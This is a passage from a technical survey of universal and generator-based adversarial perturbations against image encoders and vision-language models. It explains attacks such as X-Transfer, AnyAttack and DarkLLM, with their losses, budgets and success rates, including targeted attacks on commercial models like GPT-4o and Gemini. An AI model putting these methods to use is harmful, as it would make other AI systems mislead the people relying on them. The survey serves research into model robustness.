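4. After each pass through the sample, stop if δ fools more than the share q. Otherwise make another pass.

They computed the patterns from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten per category, with a budget of 10/255, and tested them on 50,000 others. The fooling rate, the share of images whose label changed, ranged from 77.8 to 93.7 per cent across six classifiers. Rates on the original 10,000 were at most two points higher, so the patterns had hardly overfitted. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per category, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 per cent of new images.

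One pattern can fool many images because the decision boundaries around different images face in similar directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the direction of the shortest route to the boundary for many images and found that a small number of directions accounted for most of these routes. A random mixture of the 100 leading directions fooled nearly 38 per cent of a separate set of images. Random noise of the same overall size fooled 10 per cent, and the optimised pattern fooled 85 per cent. Shuffling the sample produced different patterns that met the same conditions, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.1 between them.

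Under one pattern, GoogLeNet assigned most images to a few "dominant labels", although the algorithm does not favour any label. The suggested explanation is that these labels occupy large regions of pixel space, so they are easy to reach from almost anywhere.

The patterns also worked to some extent on networks other than the ones they were computed on. One computed on VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on at least 53 per cent of images, and one computed on GoogLeNet fooled its other five on 39 to 46 per cent. But the images used to compute the patterns came from the networks' own training data, so these results don't show whether the attack works when the attacker has only a different kind of photograph.

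### Doing without the photographs

Mopuri and colleagues tested this by giving the same algorithm 10,000 photographs from Places-205, a collection of scenes, to attack classifiers trained on ImageNet. The fooling rate on GoogLeNet was 28.2 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent for the pattern made from ImageNet photographs. The drop was smaller on CaffeNet, from 93.3 to 73.1 per cent. When they replaced the photographs with Gaussian noise, the pattern fooled GoogLeNet on 10.6 per cent of images, about the same as a random pattern (10.3 per cent). The third step of the algorithm depends on the boundaries near the sample images, and those near a noise image are probably a poor guide to those near a photograph.

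Their own method, GD-UAP, makes no use of decision boundaries. It feeds the pattern to the network without any image and tries to make every layer respond as strongly as possible:

minimise −log ∏ᵢ ‖lᵢ(δ)‖₂ over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where lᵢ(δ) is the output of the i-th convolutional layer when δ is the input. The idea is that each layer detects features such as edges and textures, so a pattern that sets off many of these detectors at once gives the next layer false information. In VGG-16, the relative change in the features grew from layer to layer.

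The product in this formula keeps any one layer from dominating. Suppose two layers have outputs of size 1,000 and 10. Doubling either output doubles the product, so the optimisation gains equally from disturbing either layer. In a sum, doubling the first would add 1,000 and doubling the second only 10. Mopuri and colleagues found that the product gave stronger patterns. Their method built on *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017), which maximised the average activation instead.

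Optimising the pattern alone has a drawback, because the network never processes it on top of a signal as strong as a real photograph. The pattern's values lie between −10 and 10, while a photograph's pixels run from 0 to 255. A second version of GD-UAP therefore adds δ to random noise and feeds the sum to the network. The noise is Gaussian, with the same mean as the training images and a spread that puts 99.9 per cent of values between 0 and 255. A third version replaces the noise with real training images but keeps the same loss.

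The pattern soon reaches the maximum allowed change at many pixels, where further steps in the same direction have no effect. Whenever the share of these saturated pixels stops growing, the algorithm halves the whole pattern and continues. Halving preserves the pattern's shape while allowing further steps to change it.

The table shows fooling rates on ImageNet at a budget of 10/255, for patterns computed on the network under attack. The last column gives the results that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported.

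| Network | Random pattern | GD-UAP, no images | GD-UAP, Gaussian noise | GD-UAP, ImageNet images | Boundary method, ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 93.3 |
| VGG-F | 12.6 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3 | 58.6 | 71.4 | 83.5 | 78.9 |
| VGG-16 | 8.6 | 45.5 | 63.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| VGG-19 | 8.4 | 40.7 | 64.7 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0 | 29.8 | 37.3 | 66.7 | 84.0 |

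The noise adds about 12 points on average, and real images add about 12 more. Real images help only a little on the two oldest networks but a great deal on ResNet-152, the deepest. GD-UAP is not quite "data-free", because it uses 1,000 photographs from an unrelated dataset to decide when to stop, and the Gaussian version needs the mean of the training images.

Patterns made with the same loss also harmed segmentation and depth estimation. Segmentation is scored by mean IoU, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct regions. With Gaussian noise as the stand-in, the patterns lowered mean IoU from 46.2 to 10.4 on the weakest of four models and from 74.9 to 58.7 on the strongest. Random patterns lowered it by less than two points on each model.

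For depth estimation, which version was more effective depended on the measure. On one model, the Gaussian version reduced the share of pixels with an acceptably accurate depth from 82.9 to 46.0 per cent, while the version computed with real road scenes reduced it only to 70.8 per cent. But the road-scene version raised the squared relative error from 1.1 to 10.3, compared with 3.3 for the Gaussian version, because it caused much larger errors on fewer pixels.

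Each pattern is still specific to one task, and Mopuri and colleagues claim only that it transfers to other networks trained for that task. Huang and colleagues later tested transfer across tasks by adding two GD-UAP patterns to images for CLIP. A pattern made from a ResNet-152 classifier reduced CLIP's zero-shot accuracy by an average of 40.7 per cent in relative terms. One made from a segmentation network with the same backbone reduced it by 34.6 per cent, so most of the effect on classification remained when the source task changed.

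*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) argues that Gaussian noise and artificial jigsaw patterns are poor substitutes for real photographs because they lack semantic content. It takes that content from the perturbation itself. A universal perturbation tends to push images towards a dominant label, so the network must be treating it somewhat like a picture of something. The method therefore adds the current perturbation to noise, generates sample images from the result, and uses them to continue the optimisation.

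### A public encoder with unknown users

Universal attacks on classifiers try to change the predicted label, but a pre-trained encoder outputs only feature vectors. AdvEncoder (Zhou et al., 2023), which attacks models that users build on a public encoder, therefore has to work without labels.

Simply moving the features may not be enough, because an image can move some distance in feature space and still sit among others of its own category. Fine-tuning by the user can also shift the boundaries. AdvEncoder's main loss therefore compares the altered image with other images as well as with its own clean version. If s_j is the cosine similarity between the features of the altered image i and those of clean image j, the attack minimises

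log [exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_{j≠i} exp(s_j/τ)],

where the constant τ controls how sharply differences in similarity count. Lowering this value makes the altered image less like itself and more like the others.

A second term, with five times the weight, increases the difference in fine texture between the clean and altered images. Zhou and colleagues include it because neural networks rely heavily on texture, so they expect it to partly replace the labels used in attacks on classifiers. A third term keeps the pattern small. A generator network produces the pattern from one fixed block of random noise, so every image gets the same pattern.

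They tested the attack at 10/255 on encoders trained with fourteen methods, all with the same small ResNet-18 architecture. The table gives mean success rates over the fourteen methods, calculated from their results. STL10 contains images of everyday objects, and GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs.

| User's dataset | Encoder trained on CIFAR-10, attacker has CIFAR-10 | Encoder trained on CIFAR-10, attacker has ImageNet | Encoder trained on ImageNet, attacker has CIFAR-10 | Encoder trained on ImageNet, attacker has ImageNet |
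|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 80.1 | 84.8 |
| STL10 | 52.6 | 67.2 | 56.7 | 64.3 |
| GTSRB | 85.2 | 90.2 | 71.9 | 78.3 |
| ImageNet | 79.6 | 87.9 | 73.6 | 78.8 |

Patterns computed without any traffic signs succeeded on 72 to 90 per cent of traffic signs. Average success was higher when the attacker used ImageNet rather than CIFAR-10 in seven of the eight comparisons, including three in which the encoder itself was trained on CIFAR-10. In the eighth, encoder, attacker and user all had CIFAR-10, and the difference was about one point. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attack works better when the attacker's images resemble those used for pre-training and those of the user, but ImageNet's greater variety may matter more than its resemblance to the target.

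Success rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the encoder. When the attacker used CIFAR-10 data and the user used STL10, the success rate against CIFAR-10 encoders ranged from 30.1 per cent for SimCLR to 71.9 per cent for SupCon.

The same approach also reduced image retrieval precision on STL10, from 63–81 per cent to 22–25 per cent across six encoders. A visible patch covering 3 per cent of the picture was more effective than the faint pattern, with an average success rate above 90 per cent in classification. Both attacks still worked after the user fine-tuned the whole encoder.

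It is less clear how much of this is due to AdvEncoder's special losses. With CIFAR-10 photographs, six ImageNet encoders and STL10 as the target, AdvEncoder succeeded on an average of 56.3 per cent of images. The 2016 boundary method reached 45.8 per cent and *Fast Feature Fool* 48.8 per cent, although Zhou and colleagues helped these older methods by attaching a classifier to the encoder for them to attack.

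A pattern that works across datasets may still depend on the encoder used to compute it. AdvCLIP, another 2023 attack from the same group, uses a single CLIP encoder. When Huang and colleagues tried its patterns on unseen CLIP encoders, the average relative drop was about 3 per cent. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a milder dependence for a visible patch on infrared images. Patches computed on OpenAI's CLIP fooled that encoder on 94 to 100 per cent of images, but the average across the encoders tested was 31 to 51 per cent.

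### Many surrogate encoders

Huang and colleagues' attack, X-Transfer, computes its pattern on a pool of CLIP encoders instead of one. It solves

minimise E_x [(1/k) Σᵢ sim(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x))] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 12/255,

where fᵢ is the i-th of k surrogate image encoders, sim is the similarity between two embeddings, and E_x is the average over the attacker's photographs. This resembles VEAttack's loss, but it applies to the encoder's final embedding instead of the patch tokens and looks for one δ for all photographs. Huang and colleagues average the losses, not the embeddings, because different encoders produce vectors of different lengths.

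Computing gradients through 64 encoders at every step would be expensive, so X-Transfer selects only a few each time. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to decide which of several slot machines to play. The gambler wants to return to the machine that has paid best, but also has to try the others often enough to know what they pay. X-Transfer gives each encoder the score

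Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where Rᵢ is a running average of the similarity that remains under attack, nᵢ is the number of times it has chosen encoder i, and n is the total number of choices. It then uses the encoders with the highest scores. A high Rᵢ means that the pattern has not yet fooled the encoder, and the second term favours encoders that have had few turns.

For example, suppose that after 1,000 choices encoder A has had 100 turns and a remaining similarity of 0.30, while encoder B has had 50 turns and a similarity of 0.20. Their scores are 0.30 + 0.37 = 0.67 and 0.20 + 0.53 = 0.73, so B ranks first even though A is harder to fool.

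X-Transfer has pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders, of which it uses 4, 8 and 16 respectively at each step. It makes one pass over ImageNet in batches of 1,024 images. Five of the nine unseen victim encoders come from OpenAI, and no encoder in the largest pool was trained on OpenAI's private dataset. The other four victims are closely related to encoders in that pool. For example, one is a very large encoder trained on the MetaCLIP dataset, and the pool contains several smaller encoders trained on the same data.

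The table shows relative drops averaged over the nine victim models. The classification column also averages over eight datasets, and the retrieval columns show the drop in the share of COCO queries whose correct match ranks first.

| Surrogates in the pool | Zero-shot classification | Finding the text for an image | Finding the image for a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 42.3% | 34.5% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 63.7% | 58.8% |
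| 32 | 73.6% | 70.1% | 65.7% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 71.8% | 65.8% |

The attack improves on its predecessors only when it uses a pool of surrogates. With one surrogate, it does no better than C-PGC, an earlier universal attack designed for image-text models, which reached 51.6 per cent in classification. Meta-UAP, computed on three ordinary ImageNet classifiers without any CLIP encoder, reached 50.8 per cent.

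The benefit per added encoder falls quickly. Increasing the pool from 1 to 16 encoders adds 20.8 points, from 16 to 32 adds 4.4, and from 32 to 64 adds 2.0. Some added encoders are near-duplicates, such as versions of the same encoder saved after 31 and 32 rounds of training, so a pool of 64 contains fewer than 64 really different encoders. The larger pools also contain more large transformers, so the experiment does not separate the effect of having more surrogates from that of having stronger ones.

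### How much the selection rule adds

Huang and colleagues also tried choosing the encoders at random from the pool of 16. The resulting pattern caused a drop of 66.9 per cent, compared with 69.2 per cent for the bandit rule and 69.0 per cent for a simpler rule that uses the same reward but makes some choices at random. Moving from one surrogate to sixteen gained 20.8 points in total, of which random selection provides 18.5 and the bandit rule adds 2.3. Huang and colleagues call the reward "the primary driver" of X-Transfer's success, but these numbers fit better with their earlier remark that the sampling strategy is not the main factor. They also give only a single figure for each rule, without showing how much the results vary between runs.

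The formula may explain why the rule adds so little. With batches of 1,024, one pass over ImageNet takes about 1,250 steps. If 4 of 16 encoders are chosen at each step, each encoder is chosen about 310 times on average, after which the second term of its score is about 0.23. For an encoder chosen half as often, the term is about 0.33. An encoder therefore needs a remaining similarity about 0.1 higher than another's to be chosen twice as often, so the rule departs only moderately from choosing the encoders in turn.

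Using only a few encoders at each step saves computing time, however the attacker chooses them. For the pool of 16, the run took 8.0 days on one graphics processor with all the encoders at every step, 2.3 days with four, and 0.3 days with one. Even with one encoder per step, the pattern did about as well as the best result for that pool. Using many encoders over the whole run seems to matter, but they need not all be used at once.

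The loss matters more than the selection rule. Huang and colleagues combined the same pool and rule with the loss from ETU, another universal attack designed for image-text models. This produced a drop of 48.2 per cent, slightly less than the 49.8 per cent that ETU achieved with a single surrogate. The larger pool therefore helped a plain loss on the embeddings but not ETU's more specialised loss.

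The most frequently selected encoders were mostly large vision transformers trained on different datasets. Transformer surrogates worked against both transformer and convolutional victims, but convolutional surrogates did poorly against transformers. A mixed pool therefore includes some encoders that would be weak surrogates on their own, and the bandit rule selects them less often.

### From CLIP encoders to complete models

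The results vary much more on complete vision-language models. The table compares the relative drops caused by a pattern from one surrogate and a pattern from the pool of 64. COCO and Flickr30k test captioning, while OK-VQA and VizWiz test question answering. VizWiz consists of photographs and questions from blind people.

| Victim | COCO | Flickr30k | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 34.1 → 53.3% | 30.1 → 46.8% | 20.5 → 28.3% | 26.5 → 41.7% |
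| LLaVA-7B | 9.4 → 29.6% | 15.7 → 24.7% | 17.8 → 31.5% | 25.7 → 40.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 12.3 → 28.6% | 13.4 → 25.7% | 6.2 → 17.6% | 5.7 → 4.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 18.9 → 64.1% | 15.7 → 52.8% | 22.7 → 53.7% | 46.1 → 67.3% |

The same pattern removes 64.1 per cent of BLIP-2's captioning score on COCO and 67.3 per cent of its accuracy on VizWiz, but only 4.0 per cent of MiniGPT-4's accuracy on VizWiz. Huang and colleagues list the same EVA-CLIP encoder for both models, so the choice of encoder can't explain the difference. Image size may explain part of it. The pattern is 224 pixels wide, and they stretched it to 364 pixels for BLIP-2 and 448 for MiniGPT-4, which blurs its finest details. The networks behind the encoder also differ, and the experiment does not separate these two possible causes. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA also share an encoder, yet OpenFlamingo loses nearly twice as much on COCO.

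For every model, enlarging the pool from 32 to 64 improved the attack on captioning but weakened it on VizWiz, by 1.5 to 5.3 points. A better average over CLIP encoders therefore does not guarantee a better attack on each task. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* similarly found that universal patterns computed for retrieval became much weaker on captioning and on visual grounding, where a model must locate what a phrase describes.

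X-Transfer can also increase the similarity between the altered images and a target text that the attacker chooses. Huang and colleagues tried ten target texts. For classification, they added the target text to the list of categories and counted the attack as successful when CLIP scored it higher than every real category. With 64 surrogates, the attack succeeded on 80.4 per cent of images on average, ranging from 54.5 per cent on the cars dataset to 100 per cent on CIFAR-10.

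Complete models rarely repeated the target text exactly, but their captions often kept its subject. For the target "A great white shark flying over a bridge", LLaVA described a city skyline as a scene with a shark flying over a city. The captions scored between 11 and 18 on BLEU-4, which measures shared word sequences and usually runs from 0 to 100. On three of the four models, the targeted patterns also lowered COCO captioning scores more than the untargeted pattern did. OpenFlamingo's score fell by 70.7 per cent with the targeted patterns, compared with 53.3 per cent with the untargeted one.

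### Other data, other limits and the look of the patterns

To test whether the attacker's choice of photographs matters, Huang and colleagues replaced ImageNet with COCO for the pool of 16. The average drop in classification shrank from 69.2 to 65.4 per cent, and on STL10 from 46.8 to 37.3. They conclude that the attack does not depend on the surrogate dataset. But the average loss of 3.8 points is larger than the 2.3 points gained from the bandit rule, so the data matter at least as much as the selection method. Both datasets also consist of everyday photographs. Even so, the loss is far smaller than the boundary method's when it had to use Places-205 photographs against GoogLeNet.

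The pattern works better on some other kinds of image than on the kind used to compute it. The pattern computed from ImageNet photographs with 64 surrogate models caused a drop of 63.4 per cent on ImageNet, 89.4 per cent on traffic signs and 97.8 per cent on CIFAR-100.

Two other versions of X-Transfer restrict the perturbation's overall size (its L2 norm) or use a visible patch. As the pool grew from 16 to 64 encoders, the attack's success rate in classification rose from 74.0 to 89.7 per cent for the L2 version and from 49.9 to 96.0 per cent for the patch. Huang and colleagues take this as further evidence for larger pools, but some of the improvement may come from larger perturbations. Both versions add a penalty for size to the loss instead of setting a fixed limit, and the penalty was weaker for the larger pools. For the patch, its weight with 64 encoders was a third of its weight with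 16.

Many of the faint patterns resemble buildings mixed with fragments of meaningless text, and these shapes become clearer as the pool grows. To find out where the shapes come from, Huang and colleagues repeated the attack with four CLIP encoders fine-tuned on aerial and satellite images. The new patterns resembled aerial images, whether the attack used ImageNet photographs or aerial ones. The encoders' training therefore seems to shape the pattern more than the attacker's photographs do.

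When Huang and colleagues added one of the patterns to the images in several datasets, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled 99.2 per cent of CIFAR-100 images "ray" (the fish), rather than as any kind of building. It labelled 76.0 per cent of traffic signs as a warning of ice or snow. On a dataset of scenes, its most common label was "cheese factory", and on a dataset of food, the top three were all cheese dishes. Dominant labels also appeared in the 2016 experiments, but here their share of images varies by dataset. On ImageNet, the most common label, "jay", covered only 18.0 per cent of images. In the paper's examples, complete vision-language models often describe the altered photographs as book or album covers, perhaps because the patterns contain text-like fragments.

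Huang and colleagues published X-TransferBench, which contains their patterns, the patterns from the earlier attacks in their comparison, and standard evaluation code. Researchers can use it to test a new model without repeating the compute-intensive part of the attack.

X-Transfer did less well in a later comparison on Mantis-CLIP, a model that takes several images at once (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, *LAMP*, 2026). At 12/255, X-Transfer caused wrong answers in 22.4 to 62.2 per cent of cases on five benchmarks, compared with 52.7 to 84.5 per cent for LAMP. LAMP had the advantage of using Mantis-CLIP itself as its surrogate. But X-Transfer also did slightly worse than ETU on four of the five benchmarks, although it had done far better than ETU on CLIP encoders in Huang and colleagues' own tests.

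## Training a network that produces perturbations on demand

X-Transfer adds the same pattern to every picture, while VEAttack runs 100 gradient steps for each one. A third option is to train a neural network, called a generator, to produce perturbations. After training, the generator produces each new perturbation in one or a few passes, without further optimisation. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) describes such networks for attacking image classifiers and segmentation models, and reports that they produce a perturbation in milliseconds.

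AdvEncoder's generator always receives the same input, so it yields only one pattern. Later generators receive an input that varies, and this input determines what the attacker can change without retraining. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives its generator a picture that the victim should "see", while *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* uses the picture to be altered. SPARK, a generator in *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026), receives both pictures. *DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a written instruction.

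| Generator | Input | Free to change after training | Fixed by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | Features of the target picture | Target; picture to be altered | Surrogate encoders, budget |
| Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack | Picture to be altered | Picture to be altered | Target, surrogate encoder |
| DarkLLM | Instruction and random noise | Described target; picture to be altered | Kinds of goal, surrogate models, budget |
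| SPARK | Both pictures | Both pictures | Surrogate encoders, budget |

Only the second and fourth generators adapt the perturbation to the image it will be added to. AnyAttack and DarkLLM do not take that image as input, so for a given target they produce one pattern to add to every image.

### Paying for the attack in advance

A generator moves the cost of the attack from each image to the training stage. If training costs C_train, optimising one image costs C_opt and generating one perturbation costs C_gen, the generator becomes cheaper after

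N* = C_train / (C_opt − C_gen) images.

Training SPARK took about 13.1 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The trained network needs 0.37 trillion operations per image, compared with 57 trillion for 300 steps of PRAFAttack, a per-image attack whose loss was used to train SPARK. This saves about 56.6 trillion operations per image, so SPARK requires less total computation than PRAFAttack, even including training, after roughly 231,000 images.

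Even then, SPARK alone succeeds less often than PRAFAttack on six open vision-language models, at 53.4 per cent against 61.6 per cent. Shahgir and colleagues therefore also start PRAFAttack from SPARK's output instead of random noise. With a larger set of five surrogate encoders, 100 steps from this starting point do about as well as 300 steps from noise. This saves 595 trillion operations per image and lowers the break-even point to about 22,000 images.

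For a few hundred pictures, optimising a perturbation for each one takes less compute than training a generator. But the weights of both AnyAttack and SPARK are public, so anyone can download a trained generator and skip the training.

### AnyAttack: a picture as its own label

Zhang and colleagues presented AnyAttack at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. Its generator learns to make noise that causes an encoder to mistake one picture for another. Each training step works as follows:

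1. A frozen CLIP ViT-B/32 encoder turns a picture x into a vector of 512 numbers.
2. The generator turns this vector into noise the size of a picture, limited to 16/255.
3. The training code adds the noise to an unrelated picture and runs the result through the same encoder.
4. The loss rewards the generator when the new vector is close to that of x and far from those of the other pictures in the batch.

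Let z_i be the normalised vector of picture i, and z_i^adv that of the unrelated picture carrying the noise made from i. The loss for a batch of n pictures is

−(1/n) Σ_i log [exp(z_i · z_i^adv / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i · z_j^adv / τ)].

The fraction is the correct match's share of the total similarity, and τ has the same role as in AdvEncoder's loss. If the correct match has a similarity of 0.3 and the only other candidate has 0.2, the correct match's share is 0.52 at τ = 1 and 0.81 at τ = 0.07. Zhang and colleagues lower τ from 1 to 0.07 over 10,000 steps. They also pair each noise pattern with five different pictures per batch, which discourages the generator from relying on the content of any one picture.

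Because x serves as its own label, this stage needs no captions or categories, although the CLIP encoder learned from captions. Training ran for 520,000 steps of 1,800 images each on LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million image-text pairs. The total was about 936 million images, or more than two passes through the dataset.

A second stage adapts the generator to a particular dataset, such as COCO, over 20 passes. It can also add two auxiliary encoders as surrogates. For retrieval, the loss covers matching in both directions, from altered pictures to targets and from targets to altered pictures. For other tasks, training only maximises the cosine similarity between the two. The pre-training is independent of the task, but the versions Zhang and colleagues tested are partly adapted to the test.

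The table compares these versions with the best earlier attack in each test. Each score measures agreement with the target picture's text, so a higher score means a stronger attack. SNLI-VE tests whether a model can judge how a sentence relates to a picture.

| Test | Best earlier attack | AnyAttack, no auxiliary encoders | AnyAttack, two auxiliary encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO retrieval, CLIP ViT-B/16 (mean recall) | 20.9 | 26.2 | 35.9 |
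| COCO retrieval, CLIP ViT-L/14 (mean recall) | 15.2 | 17.3 | 33.7 |
| SNLI-VE classification (accuracy) | 24.8 | 17.5 | 44.8 |
| COCO captions, InstructBLIP (CIDEr) | 11.8 | 7.0 | 20.3 |
| COCO captions, BLIP-2 (CIDEr) | 9.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| COCO captions, MiniGPT-4 (CIDEr) | 2.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

Most of the advantage comes from the auxiliary encoders. Without them, AnyAttack is ahead in retrieval but behind in classification and captioning. The captioning scores are also low in absolute terms. MiniGPT-4 scored 96.7 on clean COCO pictures in the tests by Mei and colleagues, so a score of 5.3 means its captions seldom came close to describing the target.

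Zhang and colleagues asked commercial models whether the target's caption was relevant to the altered picture. The answer was "highly" or "partially" relevant for 38 of 100 pictures with GPT-4o mini and 31 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) used AnyAttack's public weights to generate perturbations meant to convey a chosen phrase, which appeared word for word in only 2 of 6,615 responses.

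### Imposing the class of one chosen picture

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* fixes the target before training. The attacker picks a "threat image" x_t and trains a generator G that receives the picture x and returns noise for it. With E as the public encoder, the loss is

2 ‖E(x + G(x)) − E(x_t)‖₂ + ‖G(x)‖₂.

The first term pulls the altered picture's features towards those of the threat image, and the second keeps the noise small. If the two sets of features were identical, every classifier built on E would give both pictures the same label, whatever its categories. In practice the features are only close, so the attack fails when a decision boundary runs between them. The attacker chooses a threat image rather than a label, so if that image shows a sheep and the user's classifier has no sheep category, the attack imposes whatever label the classifier gives the sheep picture.

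It is harder to impose a chosen class with a fixed pattern than to cause an error. An untargeted pattern only has to push each picture out of its own category, and different pictures can end up in different places. In a targeted attack, the same pixel changes have to move a dog, a truck and a ship to the same region of feature space, though they start from different ones. In a test on seven encoders, a fixed pattern imposed the chosen class on 34.9 per cent of pictures in CIFAR-10, 76.1 per cent in STL10 and 9.1 per cent in Animals-10, while the generator exceeded 99.9 per cent on all three. X-Transfer's targeted fixed patterns did work on most images, but they used many surrogate encoders.

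The main experiment covers ten pre-training methods. The table gives the share of pictures assigned the threat image's class, averaged over the ten.

| Attacker's dataset | User has CIFAR-10 | User has STL10 | User has Animals-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| STL10 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Animals-10 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 97.7% |

The attack's success depends on the attacker's dataset, even though the attacker needs no knowledge of the user's dataset. Generators trained on CIFAR-10 did worst on Animals-10, where the success rate ranged from 21.2 per cent for the encoder trained with MoCo v3 to 98.3 per cent for the one trained with SupCon. All ten encoders are small ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, so they differ mainly in training method. A separate test on CLIP ViT-B/32 gave success rates between 67.7 and 100 per cent.

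The same generators worked on image retrieval, with average success rates of 79.6 to 99.9 per cent across the nine pairs of datasets. An attack counted as successful if the search treated the altered picture like the threat image in its top ten results. Retrieval uses the encoder's features directly, so the result supports the claim that the attack doesn't depend on a classifier.

Changing the encoder lowers the success rate more. Generators trained on one of four encoders and tested on eight others succeeded on an average of 56 to 81 per cent of pictures, depending on the training encoder. A generator trained on the SwAV encoder succeeded on 93.3 per cent of pictures with SimCLR but only 3.6 per cent with VibCReg.

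Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance gave success rates from 0 to 100 per cent, although cosine had worked better for VEAttack. A contrastive loss, like AnyAttack's, left the rate near 10 per cent, about what chance would give with ten classes. The paper's explanation is that a contrastive loss needs wrong matches to push away from, and here every picture has the same target. In AnyAttack, each batch has many targets, which provide those wrong matches.

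Without the penalty on the noise, the altered pictures look different from the originals, so the hard limit on pixel changes must be fairly loose. The attack relies on the penalty to keep the changes hard to notice.

### From a written goal to a perturbation

DarkLLM places a language model before the generator so that the attacker can state a goal in ordinary language, such as making the target model identify an image as a given scene. The language model, which has about one billion parameters, outputs a special marker for the type of attack, and a small network converts the language model's internal representation of that marker into an attack vector. The generator combines this vector with random noise, enlarges the result to image size and limits it to the perturbation budget.

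The vector reaches the noise through cross-attention. Each noise position takes a weighted average of the attack vectors, but there is only one, so its weight is always 1 and every position receives the same information. Later layers have to turn this into a pattern that varies across the image.

During training, Sun and colleagues put a caption in the instruction and use the picture it describes as the target. The first loss raises the cosine similarity between the target and the altered picture in two CLIP encoders. For untargeted attacks, a second loss lowers the altered picture's similarity to the clean one in 16 CLIP encoders, an approach taken from X-Transfer. A third loss trains the generator to attack SAM (Segment Anything Model), which outlines the object at a point or inside a box that the user marks. This loss pushes SAM towards an empty outline for eight of these points or boxes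 at once.

The attacker can freely reword the goal or describe a new target. When Sun and colleagues replaced the original captions with more detailed ones written by another model, success rates on five commercial models stayed between 57 and 68 per cent. But the attacker can only request the kinds of attack covered in training. Each kind has its own marker and generator, partly because untargeted attacks were learned faster and weakened the targeted ones when Sun and colleagues trained them all together.

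For untargeted attacks on CLIP at 12/255, DarkLLM caused an average relative drop of 76.5 per cent in zero-shot classification, the same as X-Transfer with 16 surrogates. It was three to four points better in retrieval and slightly worse on COCO captions. The similar results are unsurprising, because an instruction to make the model fail gives the generator no picture or target to adapt to.

The results on segmentation are stronger. The table shows mean IoU on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes, at 10/255. The UAD attack optimises each image separately.

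| Model and prompt | Clean | UAD | DarkLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-Base, point | 50.3 | 42.7 | 2.9 |
| SAM-Huge, point | 53.6 | 48.0 | 21.5 |
| SAM-Huge, box | 74.5 | 71.3 | 46.9 |
| SAM2-Large, point | 57.2 | 52.6 | 20.2 |
| SAM2-Large, box | 74.9 | 73.0 | 49.5 |

SAM-Base was one of the surrogates, so only the other rows measure transfer. Box prompts reduce the damage, probably because they give the model the object's rough location. UAD did better in a few cases, including with point prompts for SAM-Huge on street scenes.

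DarkLLM can also aim one pattern at both CLIP and SAM. This joint pattern did far more harm than X-Transfer to SAM2-Large, but 13 to 20 points less to CLIP on four classification datasets. Sun and colleagues write that it also works on commercial models, but their figures for those models are identical to their results for targeted patterns, which come from a different generator and use a larger budget. There is therefore no evidence that one pattern works against all three kinds of model.

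### Universal and per-image attacks on commercial models

Sun and colleagues compared targeted attacks at 16/255 on a set of 100 pictures. The victim model described the altered picture and the target picture, then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack counted as successful if the rating was above 0.3. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Victim | AttackVLM, per image | M-Attack, per image | AnyAttack, contrastive loss | DarkLLM, 2B version |
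|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 86 | 60 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 89 | 59 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 | 63 | 53 | 58.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 77 | 44 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 69 | 46 | 60.6 |

M-Attack was the strongest on every model, beating DarkLLM by 4 to 24 points. However, AttackVLM's results show that optimising each image does not guarantee success. The threshold for success is also lenient, since the scoring instructions give a rating between 0.3 and 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme but differ. DarkLLM's average similarity was between 0.23 and 0.28, compared with 0.29 to 0.51 for M-Attack, so DarkLLM's patterns tend to convey less of the target than its success rates suggest.

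AnyAttack's result depends heavily on its second training stage. The version in the table used the contrastive loss that Zhang and colleagues designed for retrieval. The version trained on COCO with the cosine loss, which they recommend for captioning, succeeded on only 4 to 8 per cent of pictures.

Shahgir and colleagues obtained an even lower figure for AnyAttack, 0.4 per cent on ImageNet pictures. They used a stricter threshold of 0.5, which can't fully explain the difference because the average similarity was also only 0.05. That average is close to the 0.02 to 0.04 that Sun and colleagues measured for the COCO cosine version, so the two groups may have tested different versions of AnyAttack.

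### How much a generator depends on its training pictures

SPARK provides the clearest test of this dependence because Shahgir and colleagues ran this generator and a per-image attack on the same three image sets. They trained SPARK on 50,400 pairs from 800 ImageNet categories, with three surrogate encoders and a perturbation budget of 16/255. It refines its noise in four passes through the same network. The table gives average success rates on six open models that were not surrogates.

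| Test pictures | SPARK alone | PRAFAttack, 300 steps | PRAFAttack starting from SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures, familiar categories | 53.4% | 61.6% | 69.0% |
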